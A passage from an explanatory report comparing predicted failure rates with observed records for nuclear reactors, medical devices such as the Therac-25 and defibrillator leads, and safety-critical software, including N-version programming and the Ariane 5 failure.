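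In 1977 the NRC asked seven outside reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, to examine it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the range around it was too narrow. They found errors in both directions. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a serious fire in 1975. But it had also treated common-cause failures poorly, and the reviewers did not believe that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added as little risk as the study concluded. The NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable.

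Defenders of the study thought it was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the figure was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It agrees with the study's critics that the stated range was too narrow, and puts the error at a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect WASH-1400's finding that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error were important contributors to the risk. Six months later, in March 1979, all three combined at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and melted part of the core. WASH-1400 had therefore been a good guide to the kind of accident to expect.

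WASH-1400's estimated accident rate is harder to judge. Siu and colleagues count that one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at American light-water reactors, the type WASH-1400 studied. This is about 260 per million reactor-years against an estimated 50, a gap ratio of 5. But with only one accident, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.13 to 29, so the estimate may have been about right. The defenders' correction, a twelfth of the WASH-1400 figure, fits this record less well, because at that rate the chance of any such accident in those years would have been only about 1 in 60.

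Current PRAs for American plants also average about 50 per million, but Siu and colleagues call the match largely coincidental. WASH-1400 gave no figures for core damage from earthquakes or from fires inside the plant, and later studies found that both can matter a great deal. In the mid-1990s, studies by the plants' owners implied about twice the current estimate. Estimates have since fallen, partly because the owners improved the plants and partly because analysts improved the models.

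### Between three and eleven accidents

More reactor accidents have happened worldwide than in the United States alone, but there is less agreement about which ones count. Every count of core melts at power reactors includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where a tsunami led to melted fuel in three reactors. That makes three accidents, or five damaged reactors. Raju adds two small melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and damage at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, for a total of eight, or six counting Fukushima once. Thomas Cochran, a critic of the industry's estimates, counted 11 in 2011. He also included a melt at Chapelcross in Scotland and two at early American reactors, the Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1.

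Which accidents to count depends on what the estimates were meant to predict. American PRAs count only accidents that damage enough fuel for a release to affect public health. The first accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel out of more than 100 tons, and the second melted one fuel channel out of more than 1,000. Raju lists a partial meltdown at Greifswald, but Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) say in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* that some fuel there overheated without melting. They exclude all three events, along with experimental and prototype reactors, and count five accidents, which is the fairest number to compare with a PRA.

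Fukushima's three reactors belong in that count because, as Raju points out, each contributed its years of operation to the total. But one tsunami damaged all three, so they provide little more evidence than a single accident would. Treating them as independent gives the right average rate but overstates its certainty. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts Fukushima once and includes Chapelcross. Its four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years give a rate of 1 in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 1,400.

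Siu and colleagues collected several estimates that other analysts published after Fukushima and compared them with recent results from probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for 61 American reactors. Those results range from 4 to 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. The table adds the counts by Raju, by Rose and Sweeting, and by Wheatley and colleagues. The lowest estimate, for inland American plants, also draws on near misses.

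| Accidents counted | Rate per million reactor-years | Ratio to lowest US PRA (4) | Ratio to average US PRA (50) | Ratio to highest US PRA (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and near misses, inland US plants | 100 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (Fukushima once) | 200 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 (adds Chapelcross) | 270 | 68 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 (each Fukushima reactor) | 330 | 83 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 (adds Fermi 1) | 400 | 100 | 8 | 4 |
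| 8 (Raju) | 520 | 130 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 11 (adds early reactors) | 800 | 200 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 (only reactors of Fukushima's type) | 2,000 | 500 | 40 | 20 |

The ratios run from 1 to 500, mostly because of the choice of PRA. A worldwide average is best compared with another average, and those comparisons give ratios from 2 to 16, excluding the last row. Even these are not true gap ratios, because more than 80% of the PRA results date from 2008 or later, and they describe American plants, whereas most of the accidents happened earlier or in other countries.

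The last row counts only boiling-water reactors with the same two early types of containment, which had run for about 1,900 reactor-years. An analyst who chooses the class after seeing which reactors failed will always get a high rate. However, General Electric designed these reactors, so they are also the closest match to its 1966 claim. Three failures in 1,900 reactor-years is roughly 1,600 times one in a million. Even if the tsunami counts as a single failure, the ratio is over 500. "Catastrophic failure" in 1966 may not have meant quite what core damage means now, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

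The tsunami also shows that it was wrong to multiply the failure probabilities as if failures were independent, because one event can cause many of them. It disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

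### Can the record rule out the claims for new designs?

Reactor builders claim much lower core damage rates for their new designs than PRAs give for existing plants. Areva claimed 0.7 per million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse claimed 0.5 for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave 0.1 for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju tested all three figures against the worldwide operating record.

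The test treats every possible accident rate as equally likely at first, then uses Bayes's theorem to update on the accidents that happened. If the true rate is λ, the expected number of accidents in T reactor-years is λT, and the probability of exactly n accidents is (λT)ⁿe^(−λT)/n!. When λT is small, the probability that the true rate is at or below a claimed λ is about (λT)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!. For the EPR's claimed rate and 15,247 reactor-years, λT is 0.011. The probability that the claim is right is then about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ with eight accidents and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ with six, and it would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ even with three.

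The weak point in Raju's test is the assumption that a new design has the same accident rate as older ones. No EPR or AP1000 was running by the end of 2012, when Raju's data stop. Another version of the test allows for reactors becoming safer with experience, and still gives a probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the EPR. But this version assumes in advance that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the first commercial ones. The EPR's claimed rate is about 740 times lower than the average in Raju's record, so the assumption largely rejects the claim before any accidents are considered.

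Siu and colleagues do not accept that whole plants are exchangeable, because plants differ in design, site and operation, and decades of improvements have changed them. They were answering other papers, but their reasons apply here too. Among American boiling-water reactors alone, PRA results vary twentyfold, from 4 to 80 per million. When a member of the public asked the NRC to use the global accident rate in deciding whether to renew the licence of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, its staff refused for the same reasons. In 1975, WASH-1400 had similarly warned against applying its figure to the reactors of the year 2000.

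The NRC's staff are right that a global average is a poor estimate for one plant today, because it gives a plant on a quiet inland river the same risk as one on a coast exposed to tsunamis. But analysts can still test PRAs as a group, even if no two plants are alike. If every PRA is correct, the expected accident rate is the sum of the plants' estimated frequencies, or about one accident in 200 years for the current American fleet. Far more accidents than that would count against the PRAs as a group, though the total wouldn't show which ones were wrong.

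When engineers fix a weakness that an accident exposed, the old accident rate becomes a poor forecast of future accidents. But the fix does not make an estimate from before the accident more accurate if that estimate left the weakness out.

Raju's test does show that reactors in general have been far less safe than the new designs are claimed to be. A builder who claims 0.7 accidents per million reactor-years therefore has to show why the new design is several hundred times safer than the past average, and operating experience cannot prove this. By the rule of three, directly supporting the EPR's figure would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident, some 280 times the world's total up to 2012. Siu and colleagues give a range of 0.04 to 2 per million for new designs generally, so the same problem affects nearly all of them. But the lack of supporting evidence does not disprove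 the claims, and Raju goes too far in concluding that the record has "conclusively falsified" them.

Raju also argues that the builders do not believe their own numbers. Indian law lets the operator recover some of the cost of an accident from a supplier of substandard equipment, and foreign suppliers refused to build on those terms. If the rate at Kudankulam were 0.1 per million, insuring a reactor against the full legal limit on liability would cost about 2,500 rupees a year, or roughly $40. The refusal supports Raju's argument, but it has other possible explanations. A company may be unwilling to accept even a remote chance of bankruptcy, and as Raju notes, a future government could ignore the limit.

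Future operating experience could settle part of the argument. Rose and Sweeting calculate that the expected number of core melts in 25 years is about three for a world with 443 reactors. It would be about 0.55 if all those reactors had the average core-melt rate estimated in American PRAs. The chance of 25 years without a core melt would be 5% at the first rate and 57% at the second.

### Scoring the near misses

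No American reactor has had a core damage accident since Three Mile Island. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts about 3,440 American reactor-years from 1980 onwards. At the average PRA value, the chance of no accidents in that time was 84%. At the worldwide rate of five accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, it was about 32%. The absence of accidents therefore favours the PRA value over the worldwide rate, but by a factor of less than three.

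Near misses can provide more evidence, as Feynman argued for the Shuttle. Analysts call a near miss a precursor if it would have damaged the core had something else also gone wrong. They enter the failures that occurred into a PRA model and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, which is called the conditional core damage probability. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of core damage frequency. For example, if a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years and has one precursor with a probability of 0.1 and five with a probability of 0.01, the probabilities add up to 0.15. The estimated rate is then 150 core damage events per million reactor-years, although no reactor was damaged.

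Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres from the Daiichi plant, had a near miss of this kind in 2011. The same tsunami flooded it, but one of its four external power lines survived, and its operators kept control of all four reactors.

The NRC's first results, for 1969 to 1979, gave a rate of about 2,300 per million reactor-years, or 1 in 430. This is 46 times the figure in WASH-1400, which was published during that period. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a score of 1 because the core did melt. Wheatley and colleagues regard this as overcounting, since a valve that stuck open there might have closed, and the same events would not always end in a melt.

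The objection matters, but it explains only part of the gap between the earlier estimate and the observed rate. The scores that Wheatley and colleagues use imply a rate of about 2,200 per million before 1980, and Three Mile Island accounts for just over half of it. Without that accident, the rate would be about 1,000 per million, still 20 times the WASH-1400 figure.

However, the scores are uncertain. Estimates of the conditional probability for the Browns Ferry fire range from 0.03 to 0.40, according to Siu, Coyne and colleagues in *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*. Using the top of that range instead of the bottom would raise the rate before 1980 by about 430 per million, which is more than eight times the WASH-1400 estimate.

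Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, estimated the core melt rate from operating experience, including near misses, and then updated the estimate with the WASH-1400 figure, which they treated as the opinion of a single expert. The size of the update depended on the expert's credibility, and their model of credibility took the critics' views into account.

Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average rate of 60 per million for American plants from 1980 onwards, about a fortieth of the rate in the 1970s. They attribute the fall to the changes that followed Three Mile Island. The new rate is 1.2 times the average PRA value, and they conclude that the near misses support current PRA results for American plants.

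This support is weaker than it looks, because the scores come from PRA models. If a model underestimates the chance that two safeguards will fail together, it will also give too low a score to a near miss in which one of them failed. The method does test how often the early steps of an accident occur and whether analysts had anticipated them. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the significant precursors in the US between 2000 and 2010.

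Near misses can also suggest that a PRA is too pessimistic. Siu, Coyne and colleagues used them to check estimates of how often fire would cause core damage, which averaged about 40 per million in recent PRAs for 20 American reactors. The near misses gave a somewhat higher rate than the PRAs if the 1975 Browns Ferry fire was included, and a much lower rate if it was left out. The NRC researchers thought the comparison without the fire was closer to the truth because plants have changed so much since then, and they saw mild evidence that fire PRAs overstate the risk. But they were uneasy about discarding the worst event because engineers had since fixed its causes. One of the main lessons of Browns Ferry was to use water promptly on electrical fires, and in 1995 staff at another plant were again slow to do so.

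To extend the method to other countries, Wheatley and colleagues had to convert official severity ratings into rough probabilities, so these results are much less precise. Eastern Europe's rate over its full history was about 480 per million even without Chernobyl, eight times the American rate since 1980. This supports the NRC's view that plants in different regions are not exchangeable. The combined rate for Japan, Korea and India was 140 per million without the events of 2011, close to the 110 for northern and western Europe and Canada. The 2011 tsunami adds another 1,210 per million to the Asian rate, although the group's earlier near misses had not made it stand out.

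## How did medical devices compare with their estimates?

Very few medical devices can be compared with their estimates, because manufacturers seldom publish a numerical failure rate. They analyse the risks of new products and file the results with regulators, whereas reactor builders publish core damage frequencies even for designs that have never run. Observed failure rates for medical devices are much easier to find, because surgeons implant some devices by the hundred thousand and several countries keep registries of them.

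A company can follow all of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, without writing down a number that anyone could later check. The standard defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and the company has to estimate both for each hazard. But it can express the probability in words such as "remote", and it sets its own limit on what is acceptable. If it cannot estimate a probability, as often happens with software, it can list the possible consequences and work from those.

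In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is an argument from a reference class, usually made without giving a failure rate. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that clearance does not require prospective testing on people. The riskiest devices go through a stricter process that normally includes clinical evidence.

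### The Therac-25

One device maker's failure probabilities did become public, because its machine injured people. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, from late 1982. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files. AECL installed 11 machines, and six patients received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. One man in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads but got between 16,500 and 25,000, according to later simulations. He died five months after the overdose.

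AECL's March 1983 fault tree for the machine gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 in a billion to "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL did not justify either number, and Leveson and Turner quote both without a unit.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment required about 100 times more beam current than electron treatment, and a target and a filter in the beam's path. Without them, the patient received the full beam. In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, saw the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a change made during that time. The same thing happened to a second patient at the hospital three weeks later.

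Nobody has published a count of treatments, so any gap ratio is rough. The Tyler machine treated more than 500 patients in two years. If all 11 machines treated patients at that rate for four years, and each patient had 30 sessions, the total was about 330,000 sessions. Six overdoses would then mean one per 55,000 sessions. If AECL's estimate of 4 in a billion was per session, the gap ratio is about 4,500. Counting only the two Tyler accidents, which match the "wrong mode" event most closely, lowers it to about 1,500. At least three of the machines had run for much less than four years, so the true ratios are probably higher.

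However, AECL's numbers left out programming errors, which caused the Tyler accidents. Its analysts assumed that testing had reduced these errors, and counted only broken hardware and random errors caused by such things as electromagnetic noise. Their figures may have been right for those faults, but the testing could not have justified leaving out programming errors. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure would only show that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 900 per hour.

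The record of AECL's earlier machines was no better a guide to the Therac-25's safety. The Therac-25 reused software from the Therac-20, which had not injured anyone. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the same bug in a Therac-20 there. It blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started making mistakes at the keyboard. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. AECL relied on software for this in the Therac-25, so the Therac-20's safety record did not apply to it, even where the two machines shared code.

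A second figure was more directly harmful. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned that part of the machine and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Four of the six overdoses came after this change, the first of them in Yakima, Washington. The physicist at that hospital later cited AECL's figure as a reason the staff had not believed the machine was to blame.

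After the accidents, AECL made a new safety analysis, this time including software. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the same investigation, AECL used a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour for every software fault, based on the machine's own history. If the 1983 figure for "wrong mode" was also per hour, the new rate was 25,000 times higher. A single rate for every type of software error is hard to defend, as the sidebar says, but AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant could not establish high confidence in two of the most dangerous functions, and AECL then fitted both with interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

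### Hips and defibrillator leads

For most implants, the maker's own prediction is not public, so the nearest substitute is a benchmark or the record of similar products. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) set a benchmark that no more than 10% of hip implants should need replacing within ten years, commonly read as 1% a year. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced its metal-on-metal ASR hip in 2003. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* gives its replacement rate as 7.5% at three years, 2.5 times the 3% implied by the benchmark. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports that 10.9% of ASR resurfacing implants in Australia's registry needed replacing within five years, compared with 4% of all other resurfacing implants.

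The ratio of 2.5 is not a true gap ratio, because the benchmark was a requirement and DePuy may have expected a better or worse result. As an estimate for hip resurfacing in general, 10% was nearly right. *Survival and revision causes of hip resurfacing arthroplasty* gives ten-year rates of 9.6% in Australia and 11.2% in the main British registry. A good estimate for the class was therefore a poor guide to this particular design. The registries caught the problem, but slowly. According to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry reported high replacement rates in 2007, and DePuy did not withdraw the implant until August 2010.

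Defibrillator leads are the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic recalled one model, the Sprint Fidelis, in 2007 because it was prone to fracture. St. Jude Medical recalled its Riata leads in 2011 after wires inside them wore through the insulation. Surgeons had implanted more than 200,000 of each, according to *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*.

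*Trends in Fidelis lead survival* reports that 51 of 604 Fidelis defibrillator leads at one institution failed during an average follow-up of 3.3 years, or about 2.6% a year. *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance* pools 17 studies of several lead families and reports 1,265 failures in 136,509 lead-years, or 0.93% a year. The Fidelis rate was nearly three times the pooled rate, even though Fidelis leads account for about a quarter of the pooled lead-years and raise that rate.

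Deaths from lead failures are much harder to count than broken wires. A search of voluntary reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) linked 22 deaths to Riata failures, but such reports don't show how many patients were at risk. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* also cites a study of 4,358 Riata patients that attributed one death to the lead.

Medtronic has since published a forecast for a new thin lead, the OmniaSecure, making it one of the few devices with a prediction that can be tested. Its engineers measured how much the lead bends inside patients, reproduced the bending on a test bench and calculated how long the wire would last. They had checked the method against the records of older leads, including the Fidelis. The American College of Cardiology's *Innovation in Defibrillator Technology* (2025) reports a projected reliability of 98.2% at ten years, and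 predicts that such modelling will become more common because trials are expensive and many lead complications appear late. Innolitics' *OmniaSecure™ MRI SureScan™ Lead Model 3930M*, a summary of the FDA file, lists data from the modelled "virtual patients" as a supplement to the trial's fracture data.

Medical Design & Development reports that the trial enrolled 675 patients and had no fractures over an average of 12.7 months. The model had forecast that 99.9% of leads would be free of fractures at two years, which means about 0.05% would break each year. With no fractures in roughly 714 lead-years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.42% a year, about eight times the forecast. The trial is better evidence that OmniaSecure leads break less often than Fidelis leads than it is that the forecast was right. At the Fidelis average of 2.6% a year, about 18 leads would have failed. Fidelis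 leads failed less often when new, but even at a quarter of that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only about 1%. Medtronic describes results through three years as consistent with its model, but nobody can check the ten-year forecast until the 2030s.

### How long the batteries lasted

Makers of pacemakers and defibrillators do routinely publish one prediction, which is how long the battery will last. The basic calculation divides the battery's capacity by the current the device draws. A pacemaker that draws 10 millionths of an ampere from a 1 ampere-hour battery should run for 100,000 hours, or a little over 11 years. *Cardiac implantable electronic devices’ longevity* (Defaye, Boveda and colleagues, 2025) took these quantities from makers' manuals and simulated 100,000 patients with different heart conditions and device settings. The resulting survival curves for older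 pacemakers were consistent with Sweden's national registry. One of the paper's five authors works for MicroPort, which makes pacemakers.

Battery life at a Portuguese hospital also matched the makers' projections. *"Real-world" analysis of battery longevity of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (de Almeida Fernandes, António and colleagues, 2023) followed 351 defibrillators implanted between 2010 and 2015, for a median of 7.5 years. After five years, 98% of the batteries were still in service, as projected. After seven years, the figure for single-chamber devices, which have one lead in the heart, was 94% against a projected 93%. Dual-chamber devices did worse, at 81% against a projected 89%, but there were only 53 of them and the difference was within the margin of error. The projections came from the makers' performance reports, which draw on devices already in use, so this is a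 weaker test than a comparison with forecasts made before launch.

Kuroda, Nagashima and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in BATTERY longevity of cardiac implantable electronic devices from real‐world data*, used the life that makers predicted for a device as it left the factory. They compared it with the actual life of 3,119 devices that two Japanese hospitals replaced between 2006 and 2023. The averages for the two commonest types, in months, were:

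| Maker | Pacemaker, predicted | Pacemaker, actual | Defibrillator, predicted | Defibrillator, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 117 | 95 | 80 | 88 |
| Biotronik | 78 | 89 | 84 | 84 |
| Boston Scientific | 85 | 104 | 71 | 83 |
| Medtronic | 114 | 105 | 89 | 81 |
| MicroPort | 132 | 108 | 98 | 97 |

Every average is within 25% of its prediction, with some above and some below. The predictions for pacemakers also vary much more than the observed averages, with a range of 54 months compared with 19. Each maker chooses its own formula and assumes its own typical settings, which probably explains part of the difference.

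Kuroda and colleagues conclude that makers have recently been overestimating battery life. Their method exaggerates any shortfall, because it counts only devices that doctors have already replaced and so omits, for example, a pacemaker that is still running after 15 years. To reduce this bias, they left out devices from the most recent fifth of the implantation years, but that cannot have removed it entirely.

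Averages also don't show how much results vary between patients. *Significant differences in the expected versus observed longevity of implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (Shafat, Baumfeld and colleagues, 2013) adjusted each device's expected life for how often it paced the heart and delivered shocks. Of 275 defibrillators at one hospital, 29% lasted less than 80% of the expected time. The share was 48% for Biotronik and 14% for Medtronic. In the Japanese data, by contrast, Biotronik's defibrillators matched their prediction and Medtronic's fell short, so a maker's past accuracy is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy with other models and patients.

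### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

By 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 900 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. There are no published failure predictions to compare with their record, which consists mainly of recalls. Recall rates don't measure how often devices fail, because a recall is legally defined as a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the FDA's rules (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). One recall can cover thousands of units that have harmed nobody, and a program can misread scans for years without being recalled. The rates are also calculated per product on the market, not per scan or patient.

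Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. By their estimate, 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk of a first recall therefore fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Rocket failures also declined over time, but companies may also look harder for faults in new products.

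Studies disagree about the causes of recalls because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues used the root causes that companies gave for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42% of them, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general, and user error accounted for only two. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that problems with use most often triggered recalls. But they counted devices for which anyone had ever reported such a problem, which were 12 of the 43 recalled devices in their sample. A report doesn't show that the problem led to the recall, so the companies' accounts are better evidence here, even though 23% of the 162 recalls were still under investigation.

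Both Lee and colleagues and Ren and colleagues found more recalls among devices without clinical testing. In the study by Ren and colleagues, companies recalled 7.8% of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of the 505 with one. The difference shrinks when the analysis adjusts for other features. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware was a stronger predictor of recalls in the statistical model than the lack of a clinical study. For a typical radiology device with hardware, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with 2.8 times the odds of a recall for devices without reported validation, but they did not adjust for hardware. Clinical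 testing may well prevent some recalls, but we can't tell how many from these studies.

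## How did software and new aircraft systems compare with their estimates?

A company can predict how long a pacemaker battery will last by measuring its capacity and the current the device draws. Software has nothing similar to measure, because it doesn't wear out. Every fault in a program is a design mistake that is present from the first day of use. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli concede that a failure rate for software is in one sense meaningless, since a program either meets its specification or doesn't.

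Programs still fail at some rate in practice because their inputs arrive more or less at random, and a faulty program gives wrong answers for a few of them. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine treated hundreds of patients in Tyler, Texas, before failing when an operator corrected a typing mistake faster than the software could handle. A program's failure rate therefore depends on how people use it, and can change even if the code stays the same.

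Suppose a program fails on each input with probability p and handles K inputs an hour. The chance that it fails at least once in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, which is about Ktp when the result is small. Flight-control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second. To keep the chance of a failure on a ten-hour flight below one in a billion, p has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

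The usual limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, directly supporting that figure takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. Butler and Finelli use a stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculate how long testers would wait on average to see one failure:

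| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They note that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so the finished program should be better than its test record. Reliability growth models estimate how much better by fitting a curve to the failure rate after each fix. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to about 1 in 1,300 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because failures would be so rare by then. Across the six programs, the estimated time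 to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a curve fitted to a handful of early bugs still holds when failures are hundreds of billions of times rarer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical requirements. Those requirements, they noted, are often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

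Bayes's theorem shows that a record without failures adds little support for a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If every failure rate λ is equally likely at first, then after T hours without a failure the probability density of λ is Te^(−λT). The chance of getting through another T hours is the integral of Te^(−2λT) over all λ, which is exactly one half. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of running for another year without failing. Engineers usually know more about a program, such as how carefully it was written, but nearly all the support for the claim would have to come from that other knowledge.

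Some software avoids this problem because it receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure at their required rate falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They expected this to help few real-time systems, partly because systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and because someone has to work out whether each answer is right. Infrequent inputs are more helpful when testing protective software that acts only in an emergency. To support a claim of one failure per 10,000 demands, such software has to pass about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible.

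Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because quantification is not always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Ashmore's argument is compatible with Butler and Finelli's, which is about extremely low failure rates in programs that run continuously.

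### Programs written separately

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates through redundancy, because the chance that several independent parts all fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. Three computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies are unlikely to break down together, so a system that takes a majority vote among them is much more reliable than any one of them. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the versions give.

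If each of three versions of a program fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. At one input a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the chance of a system failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Nearly all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming that the programmers' mistakes are unrelated.

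In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs. The versions were quite reliable, failing on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000.

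If all 27 versions had failed independently at that average rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 of the million inputs. Some versions were much better than others, which makes the expected number even lower. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on a few. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The failures probably overlapped because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones.

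Voting would still have helped, because on most of the inputs that caused any failure, only one version failed, and two correct versions would have outvoted it. The experiment is evidence against multiplying the versions' failure rates together, but much weaker evidence against writing several versions.

Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result. They add that any experiment of this kind can only measure joint failures in programs that fail fairly often. Researchers can therefore show that independence is false for ordinary programs, but they can never show that it is true for extremely reliable ones.

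Their example is a set of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If those failures were independent, a joint failure would occur about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. The developers might take that result as proof of independence and claim a failure rate 1,000 times too low.

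The question has become practical again because language models can write programs cheaply, and cost was the main obstacle when human teams had to write each version. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of a program from one specification. The 27 students made related mistakes even though they worked separately, so we can't assume that repeated attempts by one model will make unrelated ones.

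Running two copies of the same program does not protect against its bugs. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried a main and a backup motion-measuring unit that ran the same software. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but those flights were good evidence only for the inputs that Ariane 4 produced. Ariane 5's trajectory produced a value too large for the space the program had set aside. Both units shut down, and the rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to errors in the software's specification and design, and finds that the developers' extensive tests did not adequately cover the motion-measuring system.

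### What the 787 battery tests assumed

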